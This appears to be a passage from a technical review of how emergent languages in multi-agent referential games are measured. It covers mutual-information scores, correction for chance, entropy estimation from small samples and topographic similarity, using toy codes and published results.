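An entropy of 1 bit is a lot when there are four concepts and little when there are thousands. *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* therefore rescales both conditional entropies:

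consistency = 1 − H(M|C) / H(M)

effectiveness = 1 − H(C|M) / H(C).

Consistency is the share of the message entropy that reflects the concept, and effectiveness is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the message removes. The same paper combines them in the normalised mutual information,

NMI = I(M;C) / [½ (H(C) + H(M))].

This is the harmonic mean of consistency and effectiveness, so it always lies between them. The unit does not affect any of the three scores, because it cancels in the division.

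| | Consistency | Effectiveness | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Code 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Mixed sender | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Constant sender | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The constant sender's consistency is undefined because H(M) is 0. An analysis program may print 0, 1 or an error in this case, so its output is worth checking before averaging over many runs.

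Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but also makes them depend on the number of concepts. Suppose a sender has two equally common messages for every object, as in Code 4. With four objects, its consistency is 2/3. With 1,024 objects, H(M) is 11 bits and H(M|C) is still 1 bit, so consistency rises to 10/11, although each object has the same number of synonyms. Effectiveness also rises with the number of objects. If every message covers two of 1,024 objects, effectiveness is 9/10, but a receiver choosing among all the objects will still be wrong half the time.

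"Normalised mutual information" can also refer to several scores. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, note that the most popular choice is to divide the mutual information by the average of the two entropies, but that one can also divide by their geometric mean, the larger entropy or the smaller one. This choice considerably changes the toy codes' scores.

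| Mutual information divided by | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of H(M) and H(C) | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Larger of the two | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |

Jerdee and colleagues study a related problem, comparing an algorithm's grouping of objects with the true groups. They object to all four versions because the divisor depends on the algorithm's output as well as on the true groups, and would instead divide by the entropy of the true groups alone. If concepts are the true groups and messages are the algorithm's labels, this gives the same formula as effectiveness.

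They also defend the resulting asymmetry. Knowing which city someone lives in tells you the country, but knowing the country does not tell you the city. Similarly, each message in Code 4 identifies an object, but an object does not determine the message. Dividing by H(C) is better for measuring how much the receiver learns from a message, because it does not penalise harmless synonyms. But synonyms should lower the score when measuring whether agents use one message for each concept. Reporting consistency and effectiveness separately provides both measurements.

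### Correcting for chance

All these scores are reliable only if the table reflects how the sender behaves. If the table contains few rounds for each message, mutual information comes out too high.

A sender that ignores the target and writes six random symbols from a vocabulary of 64 can produce about 69 billion different messages, so 10,000 recorded rounds will almost certainly contain no repeats. Every column of the table then has one filled cell. The measured H(C|M) is therefore 0 and effectiveness is 1, although the messages carry no information about the target.

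Jerdee and colleagues describe the same failure in algorithms that sort objects into groups. An algorithm that puts every object in its own group has learned nothing about the true groups, yet its grouping has the highest possible mutual information with them.

The bias also appears in less extreme cases. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) assigned data points to groups at random and compared the result with a fixed "true" grouping, repeating this 10,000 times for each number of random groups. The average normalised mutual information rose steadily with the number of groups, and the effect was strongest when there were few data points per group. In emergent languages, a sender with many rare messages therefore has an unfair advantage over one with a few common messages.

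Vinh and colleagues' solution has the same form as the correction of accuracy for guessing. The value expected by chance, E, is the average mutual information over all the ways of shuffling which message goes with which concept. Shuffling leaves each concept and message as common as before but removes any real link between them. Vinh and colleagues derive an exact formula for E, and an experimenter can also estimate it by shuffling the data many times.

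The version that Mu and Goodman use is

AMI = [I(M;C) − E] / [max(H(M), H(C)) − E],

where AMI stands for adjusted mutual information. It is 1 for a perfect one-to-one match and 0 for a link no stronger than chance. It can also fall slightly below 0 if the link is weaker than the shuffled average.

The correction can be large when the sample is very small. For example, an experimenter might record eight rounds, two for each object, in which the sender of Code 4 happens to use each of its eight messages once.

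| | I(M;C) | Average after shuffling | AMI from 8 rounds | AMI with unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 2 | 1.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Code 3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Code 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

In a sample of this size, chance alone would produce more than half of Code 1's 2 bits and all of Code 4's. No message in Code 4 occurs twice, so any shuffle gives a table with one filled cell per column, and the data provide no evidence that the messages mean anything. With more rounds, the messages recur with the same objects, the shuffled average falls towards 0, and the score rises towards 2/3.

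A low AMI can mean that the messages have little to do with the concepts, that the code has many synonyms, or that the sample is too small. Recording more rounds helps rule out the last explanation. Researchers with access to the sender's network can use its probabilities instead of the counts, as in Rita and colleagues' formula.

Jerdee and colleagues prefer a different correction, called reduced mutual information. They treat mutual information as the amount by which knowing the algorithm's groups shortens a description of the true groups. The usual formula leaves out the length of the description of the table that links the two. When every object has its own label, this table contains the entire answer, so including its length cancels the reduction and gives a score of 0.

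### The best accuracy a code allows

H(C|M) limits how well any receiver can do. Suppose a receiver has to name the concept, has only the message to go on, and is wrong in a share *e* of rounds. If there are K concepts, Fano's inequality gives

H(C|M) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the formula using two questions whose answers would remove all uncertainty about the concept that remains after the receiver's guess. The first is whether the guess was right, and its answer provides h(e) bits. The second, needed only if the guess was wrong, is which of the remaining K − 1 concepts was correct, and its answer provides at most log₂(K − 1) bits. If the receiver is rarely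 wrong, little uncertainty remains after its guess. But the guess depends on the target only through the message, so it cannot contain more information about the concept than the message does. A receiver must therefore often be wrong if the message leaves a lot of uncertainty.

The bound sets a minimum error for every receiver but does not guarantee that a good receiver exists. In *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, Santhi and Vardy prove that a receiver that always picks the most likely concept is wrong in at most 1 − 2^(−H(C|M)) of rounds, with the entropy in bits. Together, the two results give a range for the accuracy of the best possible receiver.

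| | H(C\|M) | Lowest possible best accuracy | Highest possible best accuracy | Actual best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes 1, 2 and 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code 3 | 1 | 50% | 81% | 50% |
| Mixed sender | 1 | 50% | 81% | 50% |
| Constant sender | 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The range for 1 bit is wide because the uncertainty can take different forms. In Code 3, two objects are equally likely after every message, so the best receiver is right half the time. A sender could instead use Code 1 but make mistakes, sending the right message in 81 per cent of rounds and each wrong one in about 6 per cent. This also leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, but a receiver that trusts the message is right 81 per cent of the time.

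The range can be even wider with more concepts. For equally common concepts, Scarlett and Cevher give a simpler but weaker form of the inequality, which amounts to e ≥ (H(C|M) − 1) / log₂ K. With 10,000 objects and an H(C|M) of 5 bits, the error must be at least 30 per cent, so the best receiver's accuracy could be as high as about 70 per cent. It could also be as low as 3 per cent. For Code 3, the simpler form only gives a minimum error of 0, so small sets of concepts require the full formula.

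H(M|C) alone does not set a limit on the receiver's accuracy. It is 0 for both Code 1 and the constant sender, whose best accuracies are 100 and 25 per cent. It is 1 bit for both Code 4 and the mixed sender, whose best accuracies are 100 and 50 per cent. Uncertainty about which message the sender will choose does not hinder the receiver, because the receiver sees the message. Calculating a limit on accuracy from H(M|C) also requires H(M) and H(C), because H(C|M) = H(C) − H(M) + H(M|C).

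In an actual referential game, the receiver also sees the candidates, which can supply information that the message lacks. Scarlett and Cevher's conditional version of the inequality handles this side information by treating each case separately. For Code 3 with two random candidates, both candidates have the same colour in one round in three. In those rounds, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the error is at least 1/2. The average error is therefore at least 1/6, which matches the accuracy of 5/6 found earlier.

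The limit is for the best possible receiver of a code, and the sender's actual receiver may do worse. For example, Agent X's messages have an H(C|M) of 0, yet its own copy does no better than chance with them. A table with too few rounds also makes the measured H(C|M) too low, so the limit overstates how well a receiver can do. For the sender of random messages, one would wrongly conclude from the measured value of 0 that a perfect receiver could exist, although no receiver could do better than chance.

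## What conditional entropy has shown and where it misleads

Mu and Goodman used these measures to study why agents that succeed at a referential game so often write messages that people cannot interpret. They attributed the problem to the game itself, because a sender that only has to single out one picture can mention anything about it, whereas a word such as "triangle" has to cover many different things. They therefore compared the usual game with two others in which a message must apply to a whole class of pictures.

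### Three games with the same concepts

In the reference game, the target is a single picture, such as one red triangle. In the set reference game, the targets are several pictures of the same concept, and both agents see the same pictures. In the concept game, the agents see different pictures of the same concept, so the receiver must recognise red triangles that the sender never saw. The receiver decides for each picture whether it is a target, so random guessing is right 50 per cent of the time.

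Mu and Goodman ran each game five times with ShapeWorld, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. The table gives average results, and the accuracy figures are for concepts the agents had seen in training.

| Game | Accuracy | H(M\|C) | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 97% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| Set reference | 92% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Concept | 88% | 2.4 | 0.66 |

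The most accurate agents had the least consistent messages. If the entropies are in bits, 7.3 is equivalent to about 158 equally likely messages per concept, and 2.4 to about five. If they are in nats, the equivalents are about 1,480 and 11. In either unit, the reference-game agents had no consistent name for a concept such as "red triangle".

Replacing the single target with a set lowered the entropy by 3.4, and giving the agents different pictures lowered it by another 1.5. It makes sense that the first change helped more, because the details of one picture rarely apply to a whole set. But if both agents see the same set, the sender can still describe something peculiar to that set. Mu and Goodman also used photographs of birds, with each species as a concept, and again found more systematic messages in the set and concept games.

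The three groups of agents played different games, so the results do not show that consistency lowers accuracy. Recognising unfamiliar red triangles is harder than finding a picture that the sender has just described. A fair test would compare more and less consistent agents playing the same game.

A proof by Ben Zion and colleagues helps explain the rise in mutual information. They show that the best codes maximise the mutual information between messages and labels in a similar game, where the target is missing from the candidates and the receiver must find another item with the same label. But a code with ten synonyms for every label can also reach the maximum, so the reward alone does not explain why H(M|C) fell. Part of the explanation may be that trained networks tend to send little more information than the receiver needs, as *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* found.

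### General and specific concepts

*Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, by Ohmer and colleagues, examines concepts at different levels of specificity. The objects in the game have a few attributes, such as colour, style and shape. A concept can combine several of these ("red dotted circle") or use only one ("circle"), and the agents must communicate at the level each round requires.

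The agents learned the game and could also handle new concepts. The normalised mutual information between concepts and messages was 0.90 to 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The deviations occurred mostly in the abstract concepts, where the agents used several messages for one concept.

These scores allow a rough estimate of synonymy. If no message had been ambiguous, consistency would have been between 0.82 and 0.90, so the choice among synonyms would have accounted for 10 to 18 per cent of the message entropy.

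The synonyms seem to have come from the agents' two ways of expressing a general concept. Sometimes they left out the irrelevant attributes, and sometimes they marked an attribute as irrelevant. A sender that uses both methods has at least two messages for "circle", one that omits colour and one that amounts to "circle of any colour". It has no such choice for "red dotted circle", because every attribute matters.

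In *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies*, Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues tested agents on concepts at levels of abstraction absent from training. As the title indicates, the agents generalized by adapting their messages. An analyst who counts every change of wording as a fault would miss that such changes can help agents generalize.

The scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. Mu and Goodman corrected theirs for chance and divided by the larger entropy, while Ohmer and colleagues divided by the average of the two. Ohmer and colleagues also used objects with few incidental details that a message could encode, whereas a picture has many.

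### The analyst's concepts and the agents' own

Entropy that looks like noise may be information about something the analyst did not label. Suppose each of the four toy objects appears in two pictures, once on the left and once on the right. A sender always writes the colour and the position, so it uses four messages for the eight pictures. Its scores depend on how the analyst groups the pictures, even though its code stays the same.

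| Concepts | H(M\|C) | H(C\|M) | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Shape | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour and position | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each picture separately | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

The sender is perfectly consistent, and its messages carry an extra bit that encodes where the object is. An analyst who expects names for objects would use the first row and mistake that 1 bit for synonymy.

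The same may be true of Mu and Goodman's reference-game agents. Their H(M|C) of 7.3 could reflect random variation, or precise descriptions of individual pictures that are useless for naming red triangles. H(M|C) cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experimenter could by showing the sender exactly the same input many times. If the message stays the same, the variation comes from differences between the pictures.

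Bouchacourt and Baroni provide evidence that trained agents can group pictures in their own way. They measured how similarly the sender's network represented photographs of the same kind of thing, such as two beavers. In the original image data, such pairs were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair. After training on identical pictures, the figure was 0.57. They had considered whether agents might stop distinguishing one dog from another because the game never required it, but this would have made pictures of the same kind more similar.

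When the sender and receiver had trained on different pictures, the figure was 1.07, still well below the original. For broader classes, such as mammals and furniture, it rose from 0.61 in the original data to 0.75. These agents' messages might therefore fit the concept "mammal" better than "beaver", but similarity inside the network does not determine which symbols the sender uses.

The remedy is to compute the entropies for several sets of concepts. For pictures of shapes, these could be colour, shape, size, position and their combinations. Ben Zion and colleagues did something similar with message purity. They grouped images by message and measured the share of images that had the most common label in their group. They calculated this for each attribute of their shapes and for the labels of handwritten digits.

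The digit experiments also illustrate why each set of concepts needs its own baseline. Agents trained to reconstruct images used about 2,524 different messages, while those trained to choose among candidates used about 402. A code with more messages has fewer images per message, which raises purity even if images share messages only by chance. The experimenters therefore reassigned images to messages at random, keeping the number of images per message unchanged.

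The reconstructing agents described the digits almost perfectly, and the choosing agents had much lower purity. A third group, whose distractors always showed a different digit from the target, had the largest gain over the random baseline. These agents used only about 287 messages. Their game rewarded them for conveying the digit, so the analyst's labels were also relevant to the agents. The shapes showed a similar but weaker pattern.

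An analyst who tries many groupings may find one that fits well by luck. The analyst can guard against this by choosing the groupings before looking at the messages, or by finding the best grouping on half the data and testing it on the other half.

### Synonyms that do no harm

Some variation in messages remains even with the right concepts, and it need not be a fault. In Basque, for example, a speaker can put the verb of "Ollie saw Ernest" either after both names or between them. Similarly, a toy sender that uses *a* for red and *c* for circle could write *ac* or *ca* for a red circle, choosing the order at random.

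This free-order code has an H(M|C) of 1 bit and an H(C|M) of 0, just like Code 4. A receiver can learn it from the meanings of four symbols and ignore their order. But it would rank below Code 2 on H(M|C) alone, even though a receiver has to memorise Code 2's scrambled messages one by one.

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, argue that researchers have often mistaken such variation for a lack of structure. They replace the entropy of whole messages with four measures based on the symbols in each position. Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*, defines the measures, which all run from 0 for a regular code to about 1 for a random one.

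- Synonymy, already described, is high if a part of the meaning has no regular symbol in any position.
- Homonymy is high if a symbol can stand for many values of an attribute.
- Word-order freedom is high if an attribute, such as colour, has no fixed position.
- Entanglement is high if two attributes affect the same positions.

Conklin and Smith tested the measures in a reconstruction game. The sender described simple sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood", with 25 options each for the subject, verb and object, or 15,625 sentences in all. Its messages could contain up to six characters from an alphabet of 26. The researchers trained the agents on 60 per cent of the sentences, then tested them on new sentences that resembled the training set and on others chosen to combine words in less familiar ways. They did 20 runs for each of three network sizes.

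| Hidden-layer size | Accuracy, similar sentences | Accuracy, less familiar ones | Synonymy | Homonymy | Word-order freedom | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 800 | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Random code | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Larger networks developed more variable codes, but network size had no significant correlation with accuracy on the less familiar sentences. More regular codes generalised better early in training, but this relationship faded once the codes were regular enough for the task. The smaller networks may have developed more regular codes because they had less capacity to store rare forms, an explanation that linguists have also proposed for human learners.

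The experiment shows that agents can use a highly variable code to describe thousands of unfamiliar sentences. Conklin and Smith's conclusion that the codes are compositional follows partly from their definition, because they treat generalisation as evidence of compositionality. The experiment also does not show how codes that are nearly regular would behave, since even the most regular run had an average variation of 0.43.

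The four measures overlap considerably. Synonymy and word-order freedom use the same entropies. Synonymy takes each word's lowest entropy across positions and then averages over words, while freedom averages over words at each position and then takes the lowest average. Freedom is therefore never lower than synonymy, and the two differ by no more than 0.03 in the table. The toy codes show the same overlap.

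| | Code 1 | Code 4 | Free-order code |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(M\|C) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Synonymy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Word-order freedom | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Entanglement | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Freedom and synonymy distinguish Code 4 from the free-order code, which H(M|C) does not. But their names don't reliably indicate the kind of variation present, so it is still necessary to read some messages. Code 4 has a freedom of 0.50 even though its order is fixed, and the free-order code has a synonymy of 0.75 even though it has only one symbol for red.

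Other researchers have adopted the approach. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) applies the measures of synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom to languages produced by people and language models. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) accepts that compositional structure reliably emerges once one accounts for variation, and adds that it helps generalisation. However, Conklin and Smith found a strong link between regularity and generalisation only early in training.

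### Wording that depends on the context

Synonyms can also be useful because they suit different situations. *Information Structure in Mappings* suggests that words for roughly the same concept, such as "loves", "adores" and "fancies", let speakers convey finer information about context. If the choice of word carries information, a more detailed set of concepts would give the apparent synonyms different meanings.

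The distractors are usually the most important context in a referential game. Suppose a sender with words for red, blue, circle and square sees a target and one random distractor. It names the target's colour if the distractor has a different colour, and otherwise names the target's shape. The receiver always succeeds. The table compares this describing sender with the ranking sender from the discussion of distractors, which writes *aa* if the target comes before the distractor in a fixed order of the four objects and *bb* if it comes after.

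| | Accuracy | H(M\|C) | H(C\|M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing sender | 100% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Ranking sender | 100% | 0.46 | 1.46 |

H(M|C) gives the ranking sender a better score, although people would find the describing sender's words far easier to understand. "Red" applies only to red objects, while *aa* applies to three of the four. H(C|M) orders the two senders more sensibly here.

Neither entropy accounts for the receiver being able to see the candidates. If the analyst groups the rounds by both target and distractor, both senders have an H(M|C) of 0, because each always writes the same message in the same situation. This removes the penalty for adapting to the context but also hides the difference between describing and ranking. It is therefore best to report the entropy both with and without the distractors in the grouping.

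*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* builds this kind of adaptation into its agents. A speaker scores each word by how well it fits the target minus how well it fits the other candidates, giving the closest candidates the most weight. The paper measures agreement scene by scene, as the probability that two agents use the same word for the same target among the same candidates, so a word that changes with the candidates does not lower the score. Requiring one word per concept would have been a mistake in this game, because speakers that ignored the other candidates did no better than guessing on everyday scenes.

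Ambiguity can be harmless for the same reason. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, but the situation nearly always makes clear which one is meant.

### Too few items or rounds

Small samples can make a random code look excellent. Suppose a sender assigns each item one of 10,000 messages at random and always uses that message for it. If each item is its own concept, H(M|C) is 0. H(C|M) rises above 0 only when items happen to share a message, and a message shared by *n* items leaves log₂ *n* bits of uncertainty about which one was meant. With 1,000 items, about 90 per cent have a unique message, and the average uncertainty is only 0.10 bits.

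In the table's middle columns, each item is its own concept. In the last column, the items belong to ten equally common concepts, which the sender ignores.

| Items | H(C\|M), each item a concept | Best possible accuracy | H(C\|M), ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 95% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 63% | 0.73 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 1% | 3.26 |

The figure of 0.10 bits for 1,000 items is correct if those are the only items in the world. A receiver that memorised the whole list could name 95 per cent of them. But the result does not show how well a receiver would do on the next 9,000 items, and the code does not help a receiver identify an item it has not memorised.

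The values in the last column are wrong for small samples. The messages carry no information about the ten concepts, so the true H(C|M) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. With 1,000 items, the measured value is 0.09 bits, and an analyst would conclude that the messages remove 97 per cent of the uncertainty about the concepts.

Shuffling the concepts, as in the correction for chance, exposes this error, because H(C|M) is still about 0.09 afterwards. A permutation test formalizes the comparison by counting how often shuffled data give an H(C|M) at least as low as the real data. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) reports such tests for its measures of emergent languages on two sets of images.

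Shuffling does not help if each item is its own concept and appears only once, because every shuffle gives exactly the same entropies as the original. The analyst needs concepts that cover several items.

Shuffling shows how much of a score could be due to chance, but it does not recover the true entropy. The usual "plug-in" method puts the observed frequencies straight into the entropy formula, and on average it underestimates the true entropy, partly because a small sample misses rare outcomes. Statisticians have developed other estimators, and *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compares six of them on language data.

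The simplest correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds (K − 1) / 2N nats, where K is the number of possible outcomes and N is the number of observations. For the ten concepts and a million items, the correction to H(C|M) is 0.06 bits, which raises the measured 3.26 to the true value of 3.32. The correction works only when the sample is already fairly large. For 1,000 items, it would be about 65 bits, even though H(C|M) cannot exceed 3.32.

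Arora and colleagues tested more elaborate methods of estimating entropy by drawing between 100 and 100,000 words from word-frequency lists in five languages. The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek (NSB) estimator was usually the most accurate for the larger samples. It averages over many possible distributions, weighted so that no entropy is strongly favoured in advance. Another method did better with fewer than 2,000 words but overestimated the entropy as the sample grew.

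They also repeated a study of whether the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is associated with the adjectives people use for them. Replacing the plug-in method with NSB lowered the normalised mutual information from 20.0 to 11.4 per cent for Italian and from 20.5 to 10.5 per cent for Spanish. The association remained statistically significant in five of seven languages. Arabic and Greek, which had the smallest samples, had the two highest values under every method, so some bias may have survived the correction.

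Small samples make estimates of H(M|C) too low, usually more so for agents with many messages. Sample size is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 7.3 and 2.4 in Mu and Goodman's results, and the true gap may be wider. The adjusted mutual information of 0.04 is less reliable, because a sample in which few messages recur would also lower that score.

Measuring single symbols needs much less data than measuring whole messages. In the experiment by Conklin and Smith, each word appears in 625 sentences, which is ample for estimating how often each of 26 characters occurs in a position, but there are about 309 million possible six-character messages. For either unit, the analyst can check the sample size by repeating the calculation with half the data. If the entropy changes noticeably, the sample is too small.

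### Sampling messages or taking the likeliest one

If we always take the sender's most likely message, we miss its synonyms, but the effect on H(C|M) is harder to predict. Suppose the only two objects are a red circle and a red square. For the circle, the sender writes *aa* 60 per cent of the time and *ab* the other 40 per cent. For the square, it writes *aa* 55 per cent of the time and *bb* the other 45 per cent.

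| | H(M\|C) | H(C\|M) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled messages | 0.98 | 0.57 | 72.5% |
| Likeliest message | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Taking the most likely message makes the sender look perfectly consistent, but it also makes its messages useless and raises H(C|M), because both objects now get *aa*. In contrast, if a sender usually follows Code 1 but sometimes makes mistakes, taking the most likely message removes the mistakes and lowers H(C|M) to 0.

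Many senders also have a temperature setting that determines how evenly they spread their choices. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, for example, it controls how much the speaker explores. A high temperature adds apparent synonyms without changing what the network has learned, so comparing two senders requires the same setting for both.

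Whether to measure entropy on sampled messages or on the likeliest ones should depend on the question. Sampled messages show how the sender behaves if it also samples during play, and the likeliest messages show its preferred code. Reporting H(M|C) and H(C|M) for both methods would reveal a sender like the one in the table, which gains consistency by being more ambiguous. Accuracy should be measured on the same messages as entropy, since the entropy of messages a receiver never received cannot explain its score.

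## Measuring structure with topographic similarity

Codes 1 and 2 have the same conditional entropies, because entropy depends only on which messages match exactly. Topographic similarity also reflects how closely different messages resemble each other. It is high when similar items get similar messages, as in Code 1, where the messages for both red objects begin with *a*.

Brighton and Kirby proposed topographic similarity in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings* (2006), which simulates how human languages evolve. Bailey, Child and Weyde explain in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (2026) that changing a small part of a message in a compositional language should not change its whole meaning, so messages close in form should usually be close in meaning.

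### Computing the score

The calculation has four steps.

1. List every pair of items. N items make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the four toy objects make six.
2. Measure how different the two items in each pair are.
3. Measure how different their messages are.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

A rank correlation (usually Spearman's) compares the order of the values rather than the values themselves.

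The simplest distance is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences differ. For the toy objects, it counts the attributes that differ.

| Pair | Objects | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
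| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Topographic similarity** | | **1.0** | **−0.5** | **0.5** |

Code 1 gets a perfect score because its messages differ exactly as much as the objects do. In Code 2, objects with nothing in common get messages that differ in only one symbol, while objects of the same colour get messages that differ in both.

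Code 3 scores much higher than Code 2, although it works less well in the game. With all four objects as candidates, a receiver that knows Code 2 always picks the right object, while one that knows Code 3 picks it half the time. Code 3's ambiguity raises its score, because giving two red objects the same message counts as giving similar objects similar messages. A high score is therefore no evidence that the messages identify the objects.

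The score does distinguish Code 3 from the crossed code, which gives opposite objects the same message and scores −1.0. A constant sender has no score because its message distances never vary.

### Choosing the distances and descriptions

Bailey and colleagues list 26 studies that use topographic similarity, 24 of which compare messages by edit distance. Edit distance equals Hamming distance for two-symbol messages but can be smaller for longer ones. For example, *abab* and *baba* differ in all four positions, so their Hamming distance is 4, but their edit distance is 2 because deleting the first *a* and adding one at the end turns *abab* into *baba*. Edit distance is therefore less affected when a message shifts by one place. It can also compare messages of different lengths.

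To compare items, 12 of the studies use cosine similarity and 10 use Hamming distance. Cosine similarity measures how much two lists of attributes overlap relative to their size. If every item has the same number of attributes, the two methods rank the pairs identically and produce the same score. Otherwise they can disagree. Two animals with 20 attributes each, 15 of them shared, have a Hamming distance of 10. Two tools with three attributes each and none in common have a Hamming distance of 6, so they count as more alike than the animals. The cosine similarity is 0.75 for the animals and 0 for the tools.

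The score depends even more on how the analyst describes the items. The code of the sender that writes one symbol for an object's colour and one for its position scores 1.0 if the analyst describes the eight pictures by colour and position, 0.32 if by colour and shape, and 0.73 if by all three attributes.

Photographs have no agreed list of attributes, so some researchers compare the numbers that an image-recognition network produces for each picture. Bailey and colleagues caution that the agents' own representations drift away from those numbers during training, as Bouchacourt and Baroni found.

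The analyst must also decide how to handle an item with several messages. Code 4 can get almost any positive score, depending on this decision.

| Treatment of synonyms | Score of Code 4 |
|---|---|
| Use a preferred set, such as the messages made of *a* and *b* | 1.0 |
| Average the distances between all the messages of two objects | 1.0 |
| Draw one message per object at random | Usually 0.5 |
| Treat each object–message combination as a separate item | 0.18 |

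The last method gives such a low score because two messages for the same object differ as much as messages for opposite objects. The free-order code, in which *ac* and *ca* both mean "red circle", gets the same four results. Researchers who report a score for a sender with synonyms should therefore say how they chose the messages.

### Baselines for chance and untrained agents

A high score can easily arise by chance when there are few items. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages of Code 1 to the four objects. Eight of them score 1.0 and the other sixteen score −0.5, so one random code in three would look perfectly compositional.

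A permutation test, which here shuffles the messages among the items, reveals this problem. An ordinary significance test for correlations would be misleading because each item appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

Even a score that passes a permutation test may not result from communication. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) tested agents on 463 kinds of object described by attributes such as "has a tail". They also collected messages from untrained networks with random weights. These networks did no better than chance at the game, yet they still produced somewhat similar messages for similar objects. The paper shows this in a graph without giving a score.

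Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the result to neural networks' tendency to produce similar outputs from similar inputs. A trained sender's score should therefore be compared with the same network's score before training, not with zero.

The trained agents, which had to find the target among five candidates, had positive but low scores. The table gives results for the 363 kinds of thing used in training.

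| Longest message allowed | Distinct messages | Accuracy | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | 31 | 92.0% | 0.13 |
| 5 symbols | 293 | 98.2% | 0.16 |
| 10 symbols | 355 | 98.5% | 0.26 |

Messages with a score of 0.26 still had some visible structure. The messages for about a third of the mammals began with the same two symbols, and those for about a third of the vehicles shared a different opening. Using messages of up to ten symbols, the agents also identified 81.6 per cent of new objects, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

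In a second experiment, the agents saw computer-generated images of coloured shapes. The experimenters described each scene by its floor colour and the object's colour, shape and location.

| Game | Candidates | Distinct messages | Accuracy | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same view for both agents | 20 | 1,068 | 93.7% | 0.13 |
| Same view | 2 | 13 | 93.2% | 0.006 |
| Different views | 2 | 8 | 86.0% | 0.07 |
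| Different views, colours and shapes balanced | 2 | 5 | 90.4% | 0.06 |

The first two games had almost the same accuracy but very different codes. With 20 candidates, the beginning of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. With two candidates, the 13 messages did not reflect the attributes.

A code can be very easy to interpret and still score near zero. In the last game, the five messages sorted the objects perfectly by colour, but the code scored only 0.06, probably because it left out the other three attributes in the description.

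### The dispute over generalisation

Researchers value compositional codes largely because they should help agents describe new combinations of familiar attributes. Researchers disagree about whether topographic similarity predicts this ability.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, found no such relationship. Their receivers had to reconstruct objects with two to four attributes. The experimenters trained the agents on a random 90 per cent of the possible objects and tested them on the rest. They compared test accuracy with three measures of structure, including topographic similarity, in 141 settings. Only four settings showed a significant correlation between test accuracy and any of the measures.

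In one setting, the objects had two attributes with 100 values each. The codes with more than 98 per cent accuracy on new objects had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. Agents could therefore generalise almost perfectly with a code that showed little structure on this measure.

Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, report the opposite. They trained 30 pairs of agents to reconstruct objects with six attributes and found a correlation of 0.83 between topographic similarity and accuracy on new objects. It was 0.81 for objects that included a value withheld from training. (The main text credits the figure of 0.83 to earlier work by Rita and others, but the appendix presents it as a result for these 30 pairs.)

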